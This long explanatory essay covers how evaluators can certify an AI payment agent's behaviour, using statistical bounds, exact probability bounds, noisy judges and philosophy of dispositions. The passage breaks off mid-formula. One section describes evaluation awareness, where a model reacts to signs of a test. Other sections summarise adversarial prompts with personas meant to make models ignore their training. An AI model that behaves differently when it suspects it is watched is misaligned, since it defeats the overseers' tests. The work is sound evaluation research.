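# What evaluators can certify about how an AI model behaves under given conditions

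## What does it mean to certify how a model behaves under a condition?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Companies now connect these models to email, databases and payment systems and let them act with little supervision, so the people responsible for the results want to know in advance how a model will act in particular circumstances, such as whether it will refuse a dangerous request or stop when its documents reveal a fraud. These claims are conditional, because they describe how the model behaves when its input has some feature. An evaluator who certifies one has to decide what it covers and what evidence would be enough to establish it. Most of the tools for this come from statistics and computer science, but some come from philosophers' long debate about what it means to call a glass fragile when nobody has struck it.

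### From token probabilities to a deployed system

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a list of tokens, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. A sampling procedure picks one token and adds it to the list, and the computation starts again. The probability of a whole output y, given an input x, is therefore a product:

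P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

If a model gives the three tokens of an output probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 in turn, the output has a probability of 0.684. Other outputs share the remaining 0.316, so the same input can lead to different answers on different runs. "Conditional behaviour" means the probabilities of all possible outputs under a given condition.

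The probabilities depend on more than the model. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) list what surrounds the core function in a commercial service: the sampling procedure and its settings, instructions the developer inserts before the user's first message, filters on inputs and outputs, and outside programs that act on the model's text. They use the word "model" only for the core function and treat the rest as background conditions. They concede that this boundary is largely conventional, and suggest that anything that stays fixed across all evaluations may count as part of the model.

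For someone who vouches for a product in use, that suggestion supports a wide boundary. "System" will mean the model together with its decoding settings, system prompt, tools and filters, as the operator runs it. Even a minor setting can change how the system behaves without changing the model's parameters. Temperature, for example, divides the scores before the softmax. Suppose a model has two tokens to choose from and, at temperature 1, gives the harmful one a probability of 1 in 100. At temperature 2 the probability is about 1 in 11. Under greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, it is zero.

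### A payment agent and four claims about it

Suppose a company uses a language model to handle payment requests from suppliers. For each request, the model reads an invoice, a purchase order, the supplier's file and an email thread. It then calls one of two tools, either to release the money or to hold the request for a human. The company wants the model to withhold payment when the documents show a forgery. For example, the bank account on the invoice might differ from the one on file, and the email address might differ from the supplier's by one letter.

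"The agent withholds payment on forged requests" can mean at least four things. Let f(x) be the probability that the system releases payment on input x, and let ε be the failure rate the company will tolerate, here 1%.

| Scope of the claim | Formally | For the payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| One exact input | f(x₀) ≤ ε | On this one file of documents, character for character, the agent pays in at most 1% of runs |
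| The average over a distribution Q | mean of f(x) for x from Q ≤ ε | On forged requests like last year's, taken together, the agent pays at most 1% of the time |
| Every kind of evidence on a list | mean of f(x) for x from Qₖ ≤ ε, for each k | The agent pays at most 1% of the time on altered bank details, at most 1% on imitation email addresses, and so on down the list |
| Every possible input | f(x) ≤ ε for all x that meet the condition | However the forger words and arranges the documents, if they show the forgery the agent pays in at most 1% of runs |

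A claim about every possible input implies all the others, and a claim about every kind on a list implies one about any mixture of those kinds. Neither implication holds in reverse. Suppose 1% of forged requests come from imitation addresses, and an agent pays all of those but catches the rest. Its average failure rate is 1%, but its failure rate on requests from imitation addresses is 100%, so a criminal who finds this out will send only that kind.

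Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) formalize these distinctions in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*. They define a task as a distribution over test items together with a judge that scores each output, and a capability as a summary of the model's scores over a family of tasks. The summary can be the list of average failure rates, one per task, or only the worst of them. If each task is a single item, such as the sum of one particular pair of numbers, and the family contains all such items, the worst failure rate is an upper limit on the failure rate for any possible input. Evaluators choose the family before they choose a test. Two evaluators who disagree about whether the payment agent is safe may have different families in mind.

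### Estimates, bounds and proofs

Suppose the evaluator draws 300 forged requests at random from the distribution of interest and runs the agent once on each, and the agent pays 3 of them. The observed rate of 1% is a reasonable estimate of the true rate, but it doesn't show how far off it may be. A confidence bound is a limit on the true rate, computed from the sample by a procedure that is wrong at most a stated share of the time. At 95% confidence, the standard upper bound for 3 failures in 300 runs is about 2.6%, so the evaluator cannot yet certify that the true rate is at most 1%.

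Wu and colleagues use both numbers to define a successful evaluation. For every model in the class under consideration, the result must lie within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ, where ε is now the margin of error and δ the permitted rate of mistakes. The probability describes the procedure over many uses, so setting δ to 0.05 does not mean that this particular agent has a 95% chance of being safe.

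A proof derives a property from the system's definition, so it has no error rate and covers every input in its scope, including inputs nobody will ever run. It is sometimes much easier to prove a property of the whole system than of the model inside it. If the company adds a few lines of code that block any payment to an account absent from the supplier's file, a programmer can prove that no such payment goes out, whatever text the model writes. But the proof covers a narrower condition. A computer can check exactly whether an account is on file, but deciding whether "the documents show a forgery" takes judgement, and a forger who first gets his own account into the file will still pass the check.

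What an evaluator can show is limited by their access to the model. Black-box access means seeing only inputs and outputs. Wu and colleagues use a strict version, in which the evaluator cannot retrain, modify or inspect the model and learns only the judge's scores. They prove that black-box testing cannot in general certify that a property holds for every input, even for fairly structured classes of models, because a model can concentrate all its errors on a small set of inputs that the evaluator never tries. White-box access means that the evaluator can inspect or alter the model's internals.

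Some services fall in between and return token probabilities, which let an evaluator compute the probability of one exact output without sampling. But "the agent pays" covers every text that ends in a call to the payment tool, so the evaluator must still add up the probabilities of many outputs or sample. Harding and Sharadin point out that users with commercial black-box access may not see the filters, the inserted prompts or the calls to outside programs. An evaluator who cannot see these cannot be sure that the system they tested is the same one in use a few days later.

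### The parts of a certificate

A certificate is a claim about conditional behaviour that fills in six blanks. One for the payment agent, based on the run of 300, might read as follows:

- System: this version of the model at temperature 0.7, with the purchasing department's prompt, the two payment tools and the account filter.
- Condition: forged requests, drawn at random from the company's archive for the past year.
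- Property: the agent releases payment at most 3% of the time.
- Judge: the payment log, for whether money went out; two fraud investigators, for whether the documents showed a forgery.
- Confidence: 95%.
- Period of validity: six months, or until any part of the system changes.

Evaluators can easily overlook the judge as a source of error. Investigators who miss subtle forgeries will leave them out of the test, so the measured failure rate will be too low. The test condition needs as much scrutiny. Harding and Sharadin use the example of Kevin, who supposedly can tell Ming vases from fakes. Testing him on Yuan vases shows how well he judges Ming vases only to the extent that the two are similar. Psychologists call the similarity between the circumstances of a test and those of use "ecological validity". The company's archive has a similar flaw because it contains only the forgeries that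 somebody caught.

### Evidence presented and evidence believed

The agent's input can contain evidence about the task and evidence about the model's own situation. A mismatched account number is evidence that the invoice is forged. A supplier named Test Vendor Ltd, or a payment tool whose reply contains the word "sandbox", is evidence that somebody is running a test. The two kinds of evidence can easily appear together, because an evaluator who needs forged invoices often has to make them up. A test meant to measure P(withhold | forgery) may then actually measure P(withhold | forgery and signs of a test). These probabilities can differ if the model reacts to signs of a test, a possibility that researchers study under the name of evaluation awareness.

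A second complication is that the evaluator controls what the input contains but has much less control over how the model interprets it. The model may miss a discrepancy on page 40 of an attachment. It may notice the discrepancy but treat it as a clerical error, or treat the whole file as an exercise in which no real money moves. In all these cases, the evaluator has presented evidence that the model has not believed, in the ordinary sense of the word.

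It is disputed whether AI models have beliefs in the ordinary sense. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI "scheming", argues that findings in that field often don't justify attributing beliefs and goals to models, and that a model that can take on many roles on request has no single identity that could hold them. An evaluator can avoid this dispute by defining the condition by what the input contains, which anyone can check, but the resulting claim differs from one about belief. If an agent overlooks a forgery and pays, it violates the claim "the agent withholds payment when the documents show a forgery". It does not violate "the agent withholds payment when it recognises a forgery", because that claim covers only forgeries the agent notices. To certify the claim about recognition, an evaluator needs a way to measure recognition and a defence of that measure.

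An evaluator can partly check from behaviour whether a model is doing the task it appears to do. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model that is told to answer 57 to any question and is then asked for the sum of 23 and 34. The answer is right, but the model has not done the addition. They propose that an output counts as directed at a task if it changes when the evaluator alters something that matters to the task, and stays the same when the evaluator alters something that does not. With the payment agent, the evaluator would replace the false account number with the genuine one, leave no other sign of forgery in the file, and expect the agent to pay. If the agent still withholds payment, it may be refusing because the supplier is new. If the evaluator instead only rewords the covering email, an agent that refused before should refuse again. Harding and Sharadin accept that the test cannot separate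 two explanations that predict the same outputs in all circumstances. To separate those, an evaluator may have to look inside the model.

### Claims about cases nobody runs

The claim that an agent would withhold payment if the documents showed a forgery can be true even if the agent has never received a forged invoice. Past behaviour is evidence for such a claim, but the claim also covers situations that have not occurred. Harding and Sharadin define ability using claims of this form. On the traditional conditional analysis, a person is able to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. Because it is doubtful that models try in any full sense, they replace trying with the test of directedness. A model is able to do a task if there is some set of background conditions in which, reliably and across many queries, its output succeeds whenever the output is best explained as directed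 at the task. The evaluator therefore runs many queries under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that were not directed at the task, and looks for at least one set of conditions in which the remaining outputs reliably succeed.

This is a sensible account of ability, but it is not an account of behaviour. A model that spots forgeries only under one clever prompt has the ability, even if the company's own prompt never brings it out. And the discarded outputs, in which the agent made no attempt to check the documents, may be the ones that sent money to a criminal. A certificate of behaviour has to fix the background conditions at those of the deployed system and count every output. Harding and Sharadin's "deployment-specific abilities" partly meet these requirements, because the evaluator holds fixed whatever the developer holds fixed in use.

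Even a plain conditional such as "it would do this if that happened" is a poor guide to what a thing is like. The philosopher C. B. Martin (1994) described an "electro-fink", a machine attached to a dead wire that makes the wire live as soon as a conductor touches it. Current would flow if a conductor touched the wire, even though the wire is dead beforehand. On its reverse cycle, the machine makes a live wire dead at the moment of contact. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis (1997) imagined a sorcerer who watches over a fragile glass, ready to toughen it with a spell the instant anything strikes it. The glass would not break if struck, but Lewis considers it fragile because it is an exact duplicate of other fragile glasses from the same production line. He calls a disposition finkish if it would vanish when put to the test.

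Lewis's remedy is to look for a causal basis. Roughly, the glass is fragile if it has some intrinsic property (presumably its molecular structure) such that, if something struck the glass and it kept the property long enough, the blow and the property would together cause it to break. For AI systems, this suggests looking at the internals, because a record of outputs may fit more than one basis. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that a language model's outputs under a sample of conditions do not uniquely identify the dispositions behind them, so two systems can be indistinguishable throughout an evaluation and still differ. Looking for intrinsic properties also helps to assign credit. Lewis gives the example of Willie, a weakling with a very big brother. Anyone who bothers Willie gets hurt, but because of the brother's disposition, not Willie's. A model behind a payment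 filter is in Willie's position, and it loses the filter's protection if the company moves it to another job without the filter.

The electro-fink is an imperfect analogy for testing because it changes the wire, while an ordinary test changes only the model's input and leaves its parameters alone. A closer match may be a glass protected by packing material. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) separates this case from finks because the packing prevents the glass from breaking but leaves it fragile. Some philosophers hold that the packed glass is still disposed to break when struck. Others hold that it is disposed only to break when struck without the packing, and Hájek, in *Minkish dispositions*, recommends including the environment in the description of the stimulus. Evaluators would do well to do the same, whichever view of the glass is right. "A forged invoice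 with signs of a test" and "a forged invoice without them" are separate conditions, and results under one support a claim about the other only with a further argument.

Hájek also has a more everyday objection to "would" claims. If a glass has a 90% chance of breaking when struck, it is false that it would break, because it might survive. If it also has one strong spot, even "it would probably break" is false, because the blow might land there. Similarly, a system that samples its outputs can respond differently to the same input, so a certificate needs a probability even for one exact input. The system also handles some inputs better than others, so "a forged invoice" is too loose a condition until someone specifies which invoices, and in what proportions. One philosophical proposal is that a thing has a disposition if it would respond in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. The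 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the difficulty of weighing those cases against one another. An evaluator who certifies an average has to choose the weights, and should publish them, because the forgers targeting the company may send a different mix of invoices.

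## What does random sampling certify?

Once an evaluator has decided which forged requests to include, and in what proportions, they can draw requests at random from that mix, run the payment agent on each and count the failures. If there are none, the true failure rate may still be above zero, because an agent that fails once in a thousand runs will usually get through a hundred without a mistake. But the evaluator can calculate how high the true rate could plausibly be.

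### Tests without a failure

Let p be the true failure rate. A single run goes well with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, n of them all go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The evaluator looks for the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A clean result would be even less likely at any higher failure rate, so this value is an upper bound at 95% confidence. When n is large, the bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

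| Independent runs, none of which fail | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | As a fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | about 1 in 34 |
| 300 | 0.99% | about 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | about 1 in 1,000,000 |

Raising the confidence level takes fewer extra runs than certifying a lower failure rate. To certify a rate of at most 1%, an evaluator needs 299 clean runs at 95% confidence and 459 at 99%. To certify a rate ten times lower, they need ten times as many runs. If each run costs ten cents, the last row of the table costs $300,000, and the evaluator also has to find three million forged requests. Guided searches for rare outputs are meant to reduce this cost, but they rely on further assumptions.

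*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to public safety tests. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If these count as independent draws, a test with no failures gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% still has a 59% chance of passing all 520 prompts, and a 73% chance of passing all 313 in StrongREJECT.

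Comparing two versions of a system takes many more runs than certifying one. Kaur calculates that an evaluator needs about 3,679 prompts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. The payment company could therefore use 300 runs to certify that its agent fails at most 1% of the time and still be unable to show that its latest update changed the failure rate.

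### Tests with some failures

When some runs fail, the standard tool is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which two statisticians published in 1934. For k failures in n runs, the upper bound is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have only a 5% chance:

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summing over i from 0 to k

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n runs fail. When k = 0, the sum reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ, so the zero-failure bound is a special case. The lower bound is the value of p at which the chance of k or more failures is 5%. An evaluator who wants both bounds with a total error of 5% allows 2.5% for each.

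| Failures | 95% upper bound after 300 runs | Runs needed to certify a rate of at most 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99% | 299 |
| 1 | 1.57% | 473 |
| 2 | 2.08% | 628 |
| 3 | 2.56% | 773 |

The evaluator has to choose the number of runs before seeing the results. Suppose they plan 299 runs, see one failure, and extend the test to 473 runs, passing the agent if it doesn't fail again. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% now has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. Evaluators who want to look at the results as they come in need methods designed for that, which usually require more runs.

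Observing a failure can be evidence that a model is safer. Kaur compares two hypotheses about a model, such as that it fails 1% of the time and that it fails 0.5% of the time. In 520 runs, we would expect about five failures at the higher rate and between two and three at the lower. Exactly one failure is about seven times as likely at the lower rate, so it is evidence for that rate. When failures are much rarer, a single failure can instead be evidence for the higher rate. If the candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, one failure in 520 runs is more likely at the higher rate, but only by a factor of about 1.5.

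### Many runs of one file, or one run of many files

These formulas apply to any series of independent trials with the same chance of failure. What they certify depends on what varies between trials.

Suppose the evaluator runs the agent 300 times on a single forged file. The input never changes, so the only source of chance is the procedure that picks each token. If the agent never pays, the evaluator can certify that it pays on this file in at most 1% of runs. This is the first of the four claims about the agent, the one about one exact input. The test gives no bound for any other file. If the system uses greedy decoding, the token choices don't vary either, so the 300 runs are in effect a single run.

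Now suppose the evaluator draws 300 files at random from a distribution Q and runs the agent once on each, so both the file and the tokens vary. The agent may always pay on some files and never on others, but before the evaluator draws a file, the chance that the run will fail is the average of f(x) over Q. That chance is the same for every draw, so the formulas still apply, but they bound only the average failure rate over Q, not the rate for each type of forgery.

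Evaluators can claim too tight a bound when they mix the two designs. Thirty files with ten runs each also produce 300 results, but if the agent's answer depends almost entirely on the file, the ten runs on each file will agree, and the evaluator has learned about only 30 files. If no run fails, the results support a bound of 9.5%, nearly ten times the 0.99% the evaluator would get by entering n = 300 in the formula.

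Real cases usually fall between these extremes. Survey statisticians describe them with a "design effect", 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of results per group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With ten runs per file and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 300 results carry about as much information as 158 independent ones. Kaur notes that the same problem arises when testers produce many prompts from a few templates. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, a test set's effective size is about 70% smaller than its number of prompts. This correction is approximate, and when the grouping is strong, Kaur recommends a statistical model that represents the correlation directly.

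The two designs are easily confused. According to Kaur, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that the model gave a harmful response on four of 328 test prompts. If the prompts are the units, the 95% interval runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in total, and the card did not include how many were harmful. Readers therefore cannot calculate how often a single response is harmful, which is what a user of the model would want to know.

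An evaluator who has a fixed number of runs and wants to bound the average should use a new file for each run. Running the same file repeatedly makes sense when that particular file matters or when an attacker can try again. If a forger can submit the same file ten times, the company should count a file as a failure when the agent pays on any of ten runs. The thirty files are then thirty trials, and the certified property becomes "the agent pays at least once in ten attempts".

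### Exact bounds for a single prompt

An evaluator with access to a model's token probabilities can study a single prompt without random sampling. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that calculates guaranteed upper and lower limits on the probability that the model's response has some property. The program explores the tree of possible responses, in which each branch is a next token, and tracks how much probability it has classified.

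Suppose the payment agent answers with a short command. One computation of the model (a "forward pass") gives the first token HOLD a probability of 0.90 and RELEASE a probability of 0.06. A second pass shows that a response beginning with HOLD ends there 98% of the time, so the complete response "HOLD" has a probability of 0.882. A third shows that a response beginning with RELEASE ends there 95% of the time, so "RELEASE" has a probability of 0.057. The remaining 0.061 belongs to longer or different responses that have not yet been examined. Anywhere from none to all of these might release the money, so the probability of payment on this file is between 5.7% and 11.8%. This range has no confidence level because nothing in the calculation is random.

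BEAVER always expands the unfinished response with the highest probability. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order can resolve every response above a chosen probability in fewer forward passes. The user can stop at any time and still have valid limits, though they may be far apart.

The property can be anything that a deterministic program can check by reading the finished response. The program could be a string search, a code scanner, a classifier, or another language model that always gives the same verdict on the same text. For the payment agent, investigators have already established that the file is a forgery, so the program would only have to look for a command that releases money.

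The access requirement is harder to meet because BEAVER needs the model's full next-token probabilities. Developers can use it on their own models and anyone can use it on models with public weights, but customers of a typical commercial service cannot. The experiments used unmodified probabilities at temperature 1 and responses of at most 16 or 32 tokens. The number of possible responses grows so fast with length that BEAVER cannot yet handle an agent that writes several pages of reasoning before it acts. Wadhwa and colleagues partly avoid this problem by sampling the reasoning and bounding only the answer that follows. They tested two models on computer code. When the code drafted in the reasoning was safe, the final answer still had more than a 10% chance of being insecure in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other.

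The main experiment used five open-weight models and 300 prompts for each of three tasks. The tasks tested whether models would reveal email addresses from the Enron archive, write insecure C or C++ code, or produce toxic text. Each prompt combined an ordinary request with an adversarial instruction, such as a persona meant to make the model ignore its training. A prompt counted as risky if the model had more than a 10% chance of giving a bad response to it.

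On the toxicity task, BEAVER identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method with the same budget. But we can infer little about ordinary sampling from that comparison, because the rival method added up the exact probabilities of the different responses it drew, which is slow when there are many possible responses. If a model responds badly to a prompt half the time, an evaluator who sees five bad responses in ten ordinary runs can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is above 22%. BEAVER's advantage over ordinary sampling is that its verdicts on individual prompts cannot be wrong by chance. However, on the coding task it left between 120 and 161 of each model's 300 prompts undecided, classifying them as neither risky nor safe.

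Because the researchers drew the prompts at random, they could also use Clopper-Pearson to make a claim about the whole collection of prompts. They counted undecided prompts as not risky, which keeps the lower bound valid. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in the email task and at least 27% in the code task are risky for each of the five models. In the toxicity task, the figure ranges from at least 14% for the best model to at least 83% for each of the three worst. These results combine a per-prompt calculation that has no sampling error with a statistical bound over prompts. Because the prompts are deliberately hostile, the results don't show how often the models misbehave in normal use.

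### Writing down the distribution

To draw at random from Q, someone has to define Q precisely enough for a computer to sample from it. A company with a large archive of forged requests can draw from the archive, but an evaluator without one has to construct a distribution. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for this purpose.

A Lumos program begins with a graph whose nodes are pieces of a scenario and whose edges connect pieces that belong together. In one example, each node is a question that might lead a model to give dangerous information, and edges connect questions with similar meanings. The program picks a question at random, then twice moves to a connected question it has not used yet. It asks the model all three questions in one conversation, and a separate judge decides whether all three answers were safe. Each conversation counts as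 one trial. The program runs n trials and passes the results to a method such as Clopper-Pearson.

For the payment agent, the nodes might be suppliers, documents and forgery techniques, and edges would link each technique to the documents it suits. For example, a forger can alter the account number on an invoice but not on a delivery note that has none. Each run of the program would assemble a new request from these parts.

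Chaudhary and colleagues take care to keep trials independent, because details of the evaluation software can make one trial influence another. Every trial starts from the same initial state. Outside tools must not reuse stored answers from earlier trials or change their behaviour during the test. A language model that serves as judge therefore needs a new session for each trial, because an earlier verdict might otherwise affect a later one.

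They used the language to test Qwen-VL, a model that interprets images, as an adviser to a self-driving car. They report that it gave incorrect or unsafe responses at least 90% of the time in scenarios with right turns in the rain. In another test, they ran BEAVER on prompts from a Lumos program and found, with 95% confidence, that Qwen-3 (4B) has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under hostile prompts. The 42% from the earlier experiment is the share of prompts on which the chance of a leak exceeds 10%, so the two figures are not comparable.

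All of these numbers depend on the program that generated the prompts. The forgers who write to the company may favour a technique that the evaluator's graph omits. But Lumos lets other people read, criticize and change the distribution of prompts. A fraud investigator who thinks that imitation email addresses deserve more weight can alter one part of the program and run the test again.

### Judges that make mistakes

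The bounds so far assume that the evaluator recognizes every failure. This is reasonable for payments, because a log shows whether money went out. But the company may also forbid the agent from telling a sender which check a forged request failed, since a forger could use that information to improve the next forgery. Somebody has to read the agent's emails to find violations, and when there are thousands, that reader will probably be another language model.

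Two numbers describe the judge. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of acceptable outputs that it flags by mistake. If the true failure rate is R, the judge will flag outputs at a rate of

FPR + (TPR − FPR) × R

A judge that misses 10% of failures and never raises a false alarm flags outputs at 0.9 times the true failure rate, R. If it flags nothing in 300 independent runs, the upper bound on the flagged rate is 0.99%, and dividing by 0.9 gives an upper bound of 1.10% on R. To certify that R is at most 1%, the evaluator needs 332 runs with no flags, instead of the 299 needed with a judge that catches every failure.

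That correction is small, but the evaluator has to know the miss rate to make it. Suppose they showed the judge 100 known failures and it missed ten. The true miss rate could be higher than 10%. To keep the overall confidence at 95%, the evaluator can compute two bounds at 97.5% each, so that the chance that either is wrong is at most 5%. The miss rate is then at most 17.6%, the flagged rate is at most 1.22%, and the true failure rate is at most 1.22% / 0.824, or about 1.5%. This bound is about 50% higher than it would be with a perfect judge. It also assumes that the 100 known failures are similar to the agent's actual failures. If investigators collected obvious leaks and the agent's actual leaks are subtle hints, the judge may miss far more than 17.6% of them.

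*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a formal test. The evaluator estimates the judge's two rates from a small set of outputs labeled by people, then has the judge alone label a much larger set. Putting the highest tolerable failure rate into the formula above gives the flagged rate to expect from a system at exactly that limit. The evaluator then lowers this threshold to allow for chance in the large set and for uncertainty in both estimates. The system passes if the judge flags a smaller share of outputs than the adjusted threshold.

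In simulations with 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels, the test kept the rate of wrongful passes at about the intended 5%. If the judge was accurate enough, the test also passed good systems more often than a test that used only the human labels. Prediction-powered inference, a competing family of methods, usually did even better. It uses the judge's labels to make the estimate from human labels more precise, but it doesn't model the judge's errors, so the evaluator learns less about what is wrong with the judge.

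The method is less suitable for rare failures. Its theorem includes an error term that disappears only as the samples grow, although Feng and colleagues describe the guarantee as valid for finite samples. They warn that the approximation may become inaccurate when failures are rare. Also, if 1% of outputs are failures, 100 randomly chosen outputs will contain about one, which is too few to estimate how many failures the judge misses.

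False alarms also make a judge less useful when failures are rare. Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when a judge improves on human labels alone. If the tolerable failure rate is 1%, the true rate is 0.5% and the judge catches 90% of failures, the judge meets this condition when it raises no false alarms. But if its false positive rate is even 1%, the evaluator would do better to ignore it. Such a judge raises about twice as many false alarms as correct ones, and the evaluator has to estimate the number of false alarms from the same small set of human labels.

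Another approach is to certify the judge itself. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, bound the share of all verdicts that a judge gets wrong. They train a very small adjustment to an existing safety classifier, only 80 bits in one configuration. The bound depends on the judge's error rate on labelled examples and on the size of the adjustment in bits relative to the number of examples. A small adjustment can memorize little of the examples, so the same data can be used for both training and certification.

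With about 300,000 labelled examples from the BeaverTails dataset, the most compact judges had bounds between 16.9% and 22.6%. Standard adjustments, which took up between 0.8 million and 28 million bits, had a bound of 100%, which is no guarantee. The compact method also gave meaningful bounds with only 792 examples, so it may be useful to companies with little labelled data.

This kind of bound does not separate missed failures from false alarms. If 0.5% of outputs are failures, a judge that approves everything is wrong only 0.5% of the time, yet it misses every failure. The evaluator can still use the overall error, because the true failure rate cannot exceed the flagged rate plus the judge's error rate. But with an error bound of 16.9%, even if the judge flags nothing, the evaluator can claim only that the system fails less than about 17% or 18% of the time. To certify a failure rate of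 1%, the evaluator would need a bound on the judge's error well below 1%. Lamb and colleagues add that the evaluator must recalculate the bound if the supervised model, its decoding settings, its system prompt or the mix of inputs changes.

### Hand-picked attacks

Much safety testing does not use random samples. Red-teamers, who deliberately attack a system, collect prompts that they expect to cause trouble. They keep prompts that worked on earlier models, write variations on them, and often choose the next attack after seeing the response to the last. Kaur argues that a whole adaptive campaign counts as one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on the results of the previous ones.

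An evaluator cannot turn the results of such a test into a failure rate for the system in use. If 40 of 100 attacks succeed, that does not mean the agent fails on 40% of forged requests, because the testers chose attacks they thought were likely to work. If none succeed, the evaluator cannot put n = 100 into the zero-failure formula, which requires independent draws from a distribution, because the attacks were not drawn that way. Similarly, the 0.57% figure for a clean result on AdvBench is a bound only for a larger population of prompts that AdvBench represents, if such a population exists.

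Kaur argues that even a true random sample is not enough if it comes from the wrong distribution. Suppose a model fails only on a certain type of input. If that type is very rare in the test distribution and very common in use, the model will almost certainly pass the test and then fail nearly all the time. The evaluator therefore needs some reason to think that the two distributions are alike. Kaur compared two attack collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real conversations with chatbots. By a standard measure of text similarity, prompts within the test sets were more than three times as similar to each other as they were to the real conversations. But these were mostly ordinary conversations, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the test sets resemble real attacks, which matters more for safety. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

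An evaluator can treat a hand-picked collection as a population by sampling from it at random, as Wadhwa and colleagues did with their bank of adversarial instructions. The resulting bound holds for the bank, which is useful when the bank is too large to test in full or when attackers are likely to use the same material.

A hand-picked attack can establish that a failure exists without any sampling. One forged file on which the agent pays refutes the claim that it never pays on a forgery. To refute the weaker claim that it pays in at most 1% of runs on every possible file, the evaluator has to run that file again. If the agent pays in three of 20 new runs, the 95% lower bound for that file is 4.2%, and the claim is false however the testers found the file. The runs must be new because the testers selected the file after the agent had paid on it once, and with thousands of attempts they would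 sometimes find a file on which the agent had paid by a rare accident.

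## Does a guarantee on average hold for each kind of evidence?

Suppose 1% of the requests that reach the payment agent are forged. If the agent handles every genuine request correctly and pays every forged one, it is still right 99% of the time. It will therefore score high on a random sample of ordinary requests.

Even a random sample of 3,000 requests contains only about 30 forgeries. If the agent withholds payment on all 30, the zero-failure bound for forged requests is still about 9.5%. To collect the 299 forgeries needed for a bound of 1%, the evaluator would have to sample about 30,000 requests, and someone would have to identify the forged ones.

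An average guarantee does imply something about forgeries. Failures on forged requests are a part of all failures, so for any condition:

failure rate under the condition ≤ average failure rate / share of inputs that meet the condition

To certify a failure rate of at most 1% on forgeries this way, the evaluator must show that the average failure rate is at most 0.01%, which again takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. If the average is 1% or higher, the formula doesn't rule out that the model fails on every forgery.

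The evaluator can fix this by sampling within the condition, running the agent on 299 forged requests alone, at a hundredth of the cost. But the forgeries need to be realistic. The company's archive is incomplete, and a program that writes new ones may produce cruder work than a professional criminal. As a partial check, the evaluator can mix generated forgeries with real ones and ask fraud investigators to tell them apart. If the investigators can't, the generated forgeries are probably realistic in the ways that investigators notice, though the model may react to other differences. The evaluator also needs a separate sample of genuine requests, because an agent that withholds every payment would pass a test containing only forgeries.

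### Why no method covers every group

The same problem arises within forged requests, because there are many kinds of them. An evaluator might hope to avoid listing the kinds by certifying all large groups at once. For example, they might claim that the agent pays at most 1% of the time in every group that makes up at least a tenth of forged requests, however someone defines the group.

This claim is much stronger than it seems. Suppose the agent uses greedy decoding and pays on 0.5% of forged files. A group made up of all those files, plus enough others to reach a tenth of the total, has a failure rate of 5%. Ruling out every such group requires an average failure rate of at most 0.1%. The formula above already gives the group guarantee at that level, so the evaluator gains nothing beyond a stricter average.

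*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) proves a harder result of the same kind. In its example, a doctor has records of past patients' age, history and symptoms, and of how much their blood pressure fell after treatment. For each new patient, the doctor wants to give a range that contains the true fall in blood pressure with 95% probability. The guarantee must be "distribution-free", meaning it holds whatever the relationship between patients' features and their outcomes.

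A standard method, split conformal prediction, achieves this on average. The doctor fits a model to half of the records and measures its errors on the other half. She then makes the range just wide enough to cover about 95% of those errors. If the new patient comes from the same population, the model's error for that patient is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of past errors, so the range is right 95% of the time. However, the range could be wrong for every patient under 25 if it is right often enough for older patients to keep the average at 95%.

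Earlier work had shown that no distribution-free method can guarantee 95% coverage for each individual set of features, unless its ranges are infinitely long on average. Barber and colleagues therefore require 95% coverage only in groups that make up at least a share s of the population. One way to meet this requirement is to keep the overall error rate at or below 5% × s, because the error rate in any such group is then at most 5%. With s = 10%, that means ranges with 99.5% coverage overall.

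Their theorem shows that essentially nothing works better. Let α be the permitted error rate, and let L(c) be the shortest average length of ranges with average coverage c, for someone who knows the true distribution. If no exact set of features ever recurs, any method with the group guarantee must produce ranges whose expected length is at least

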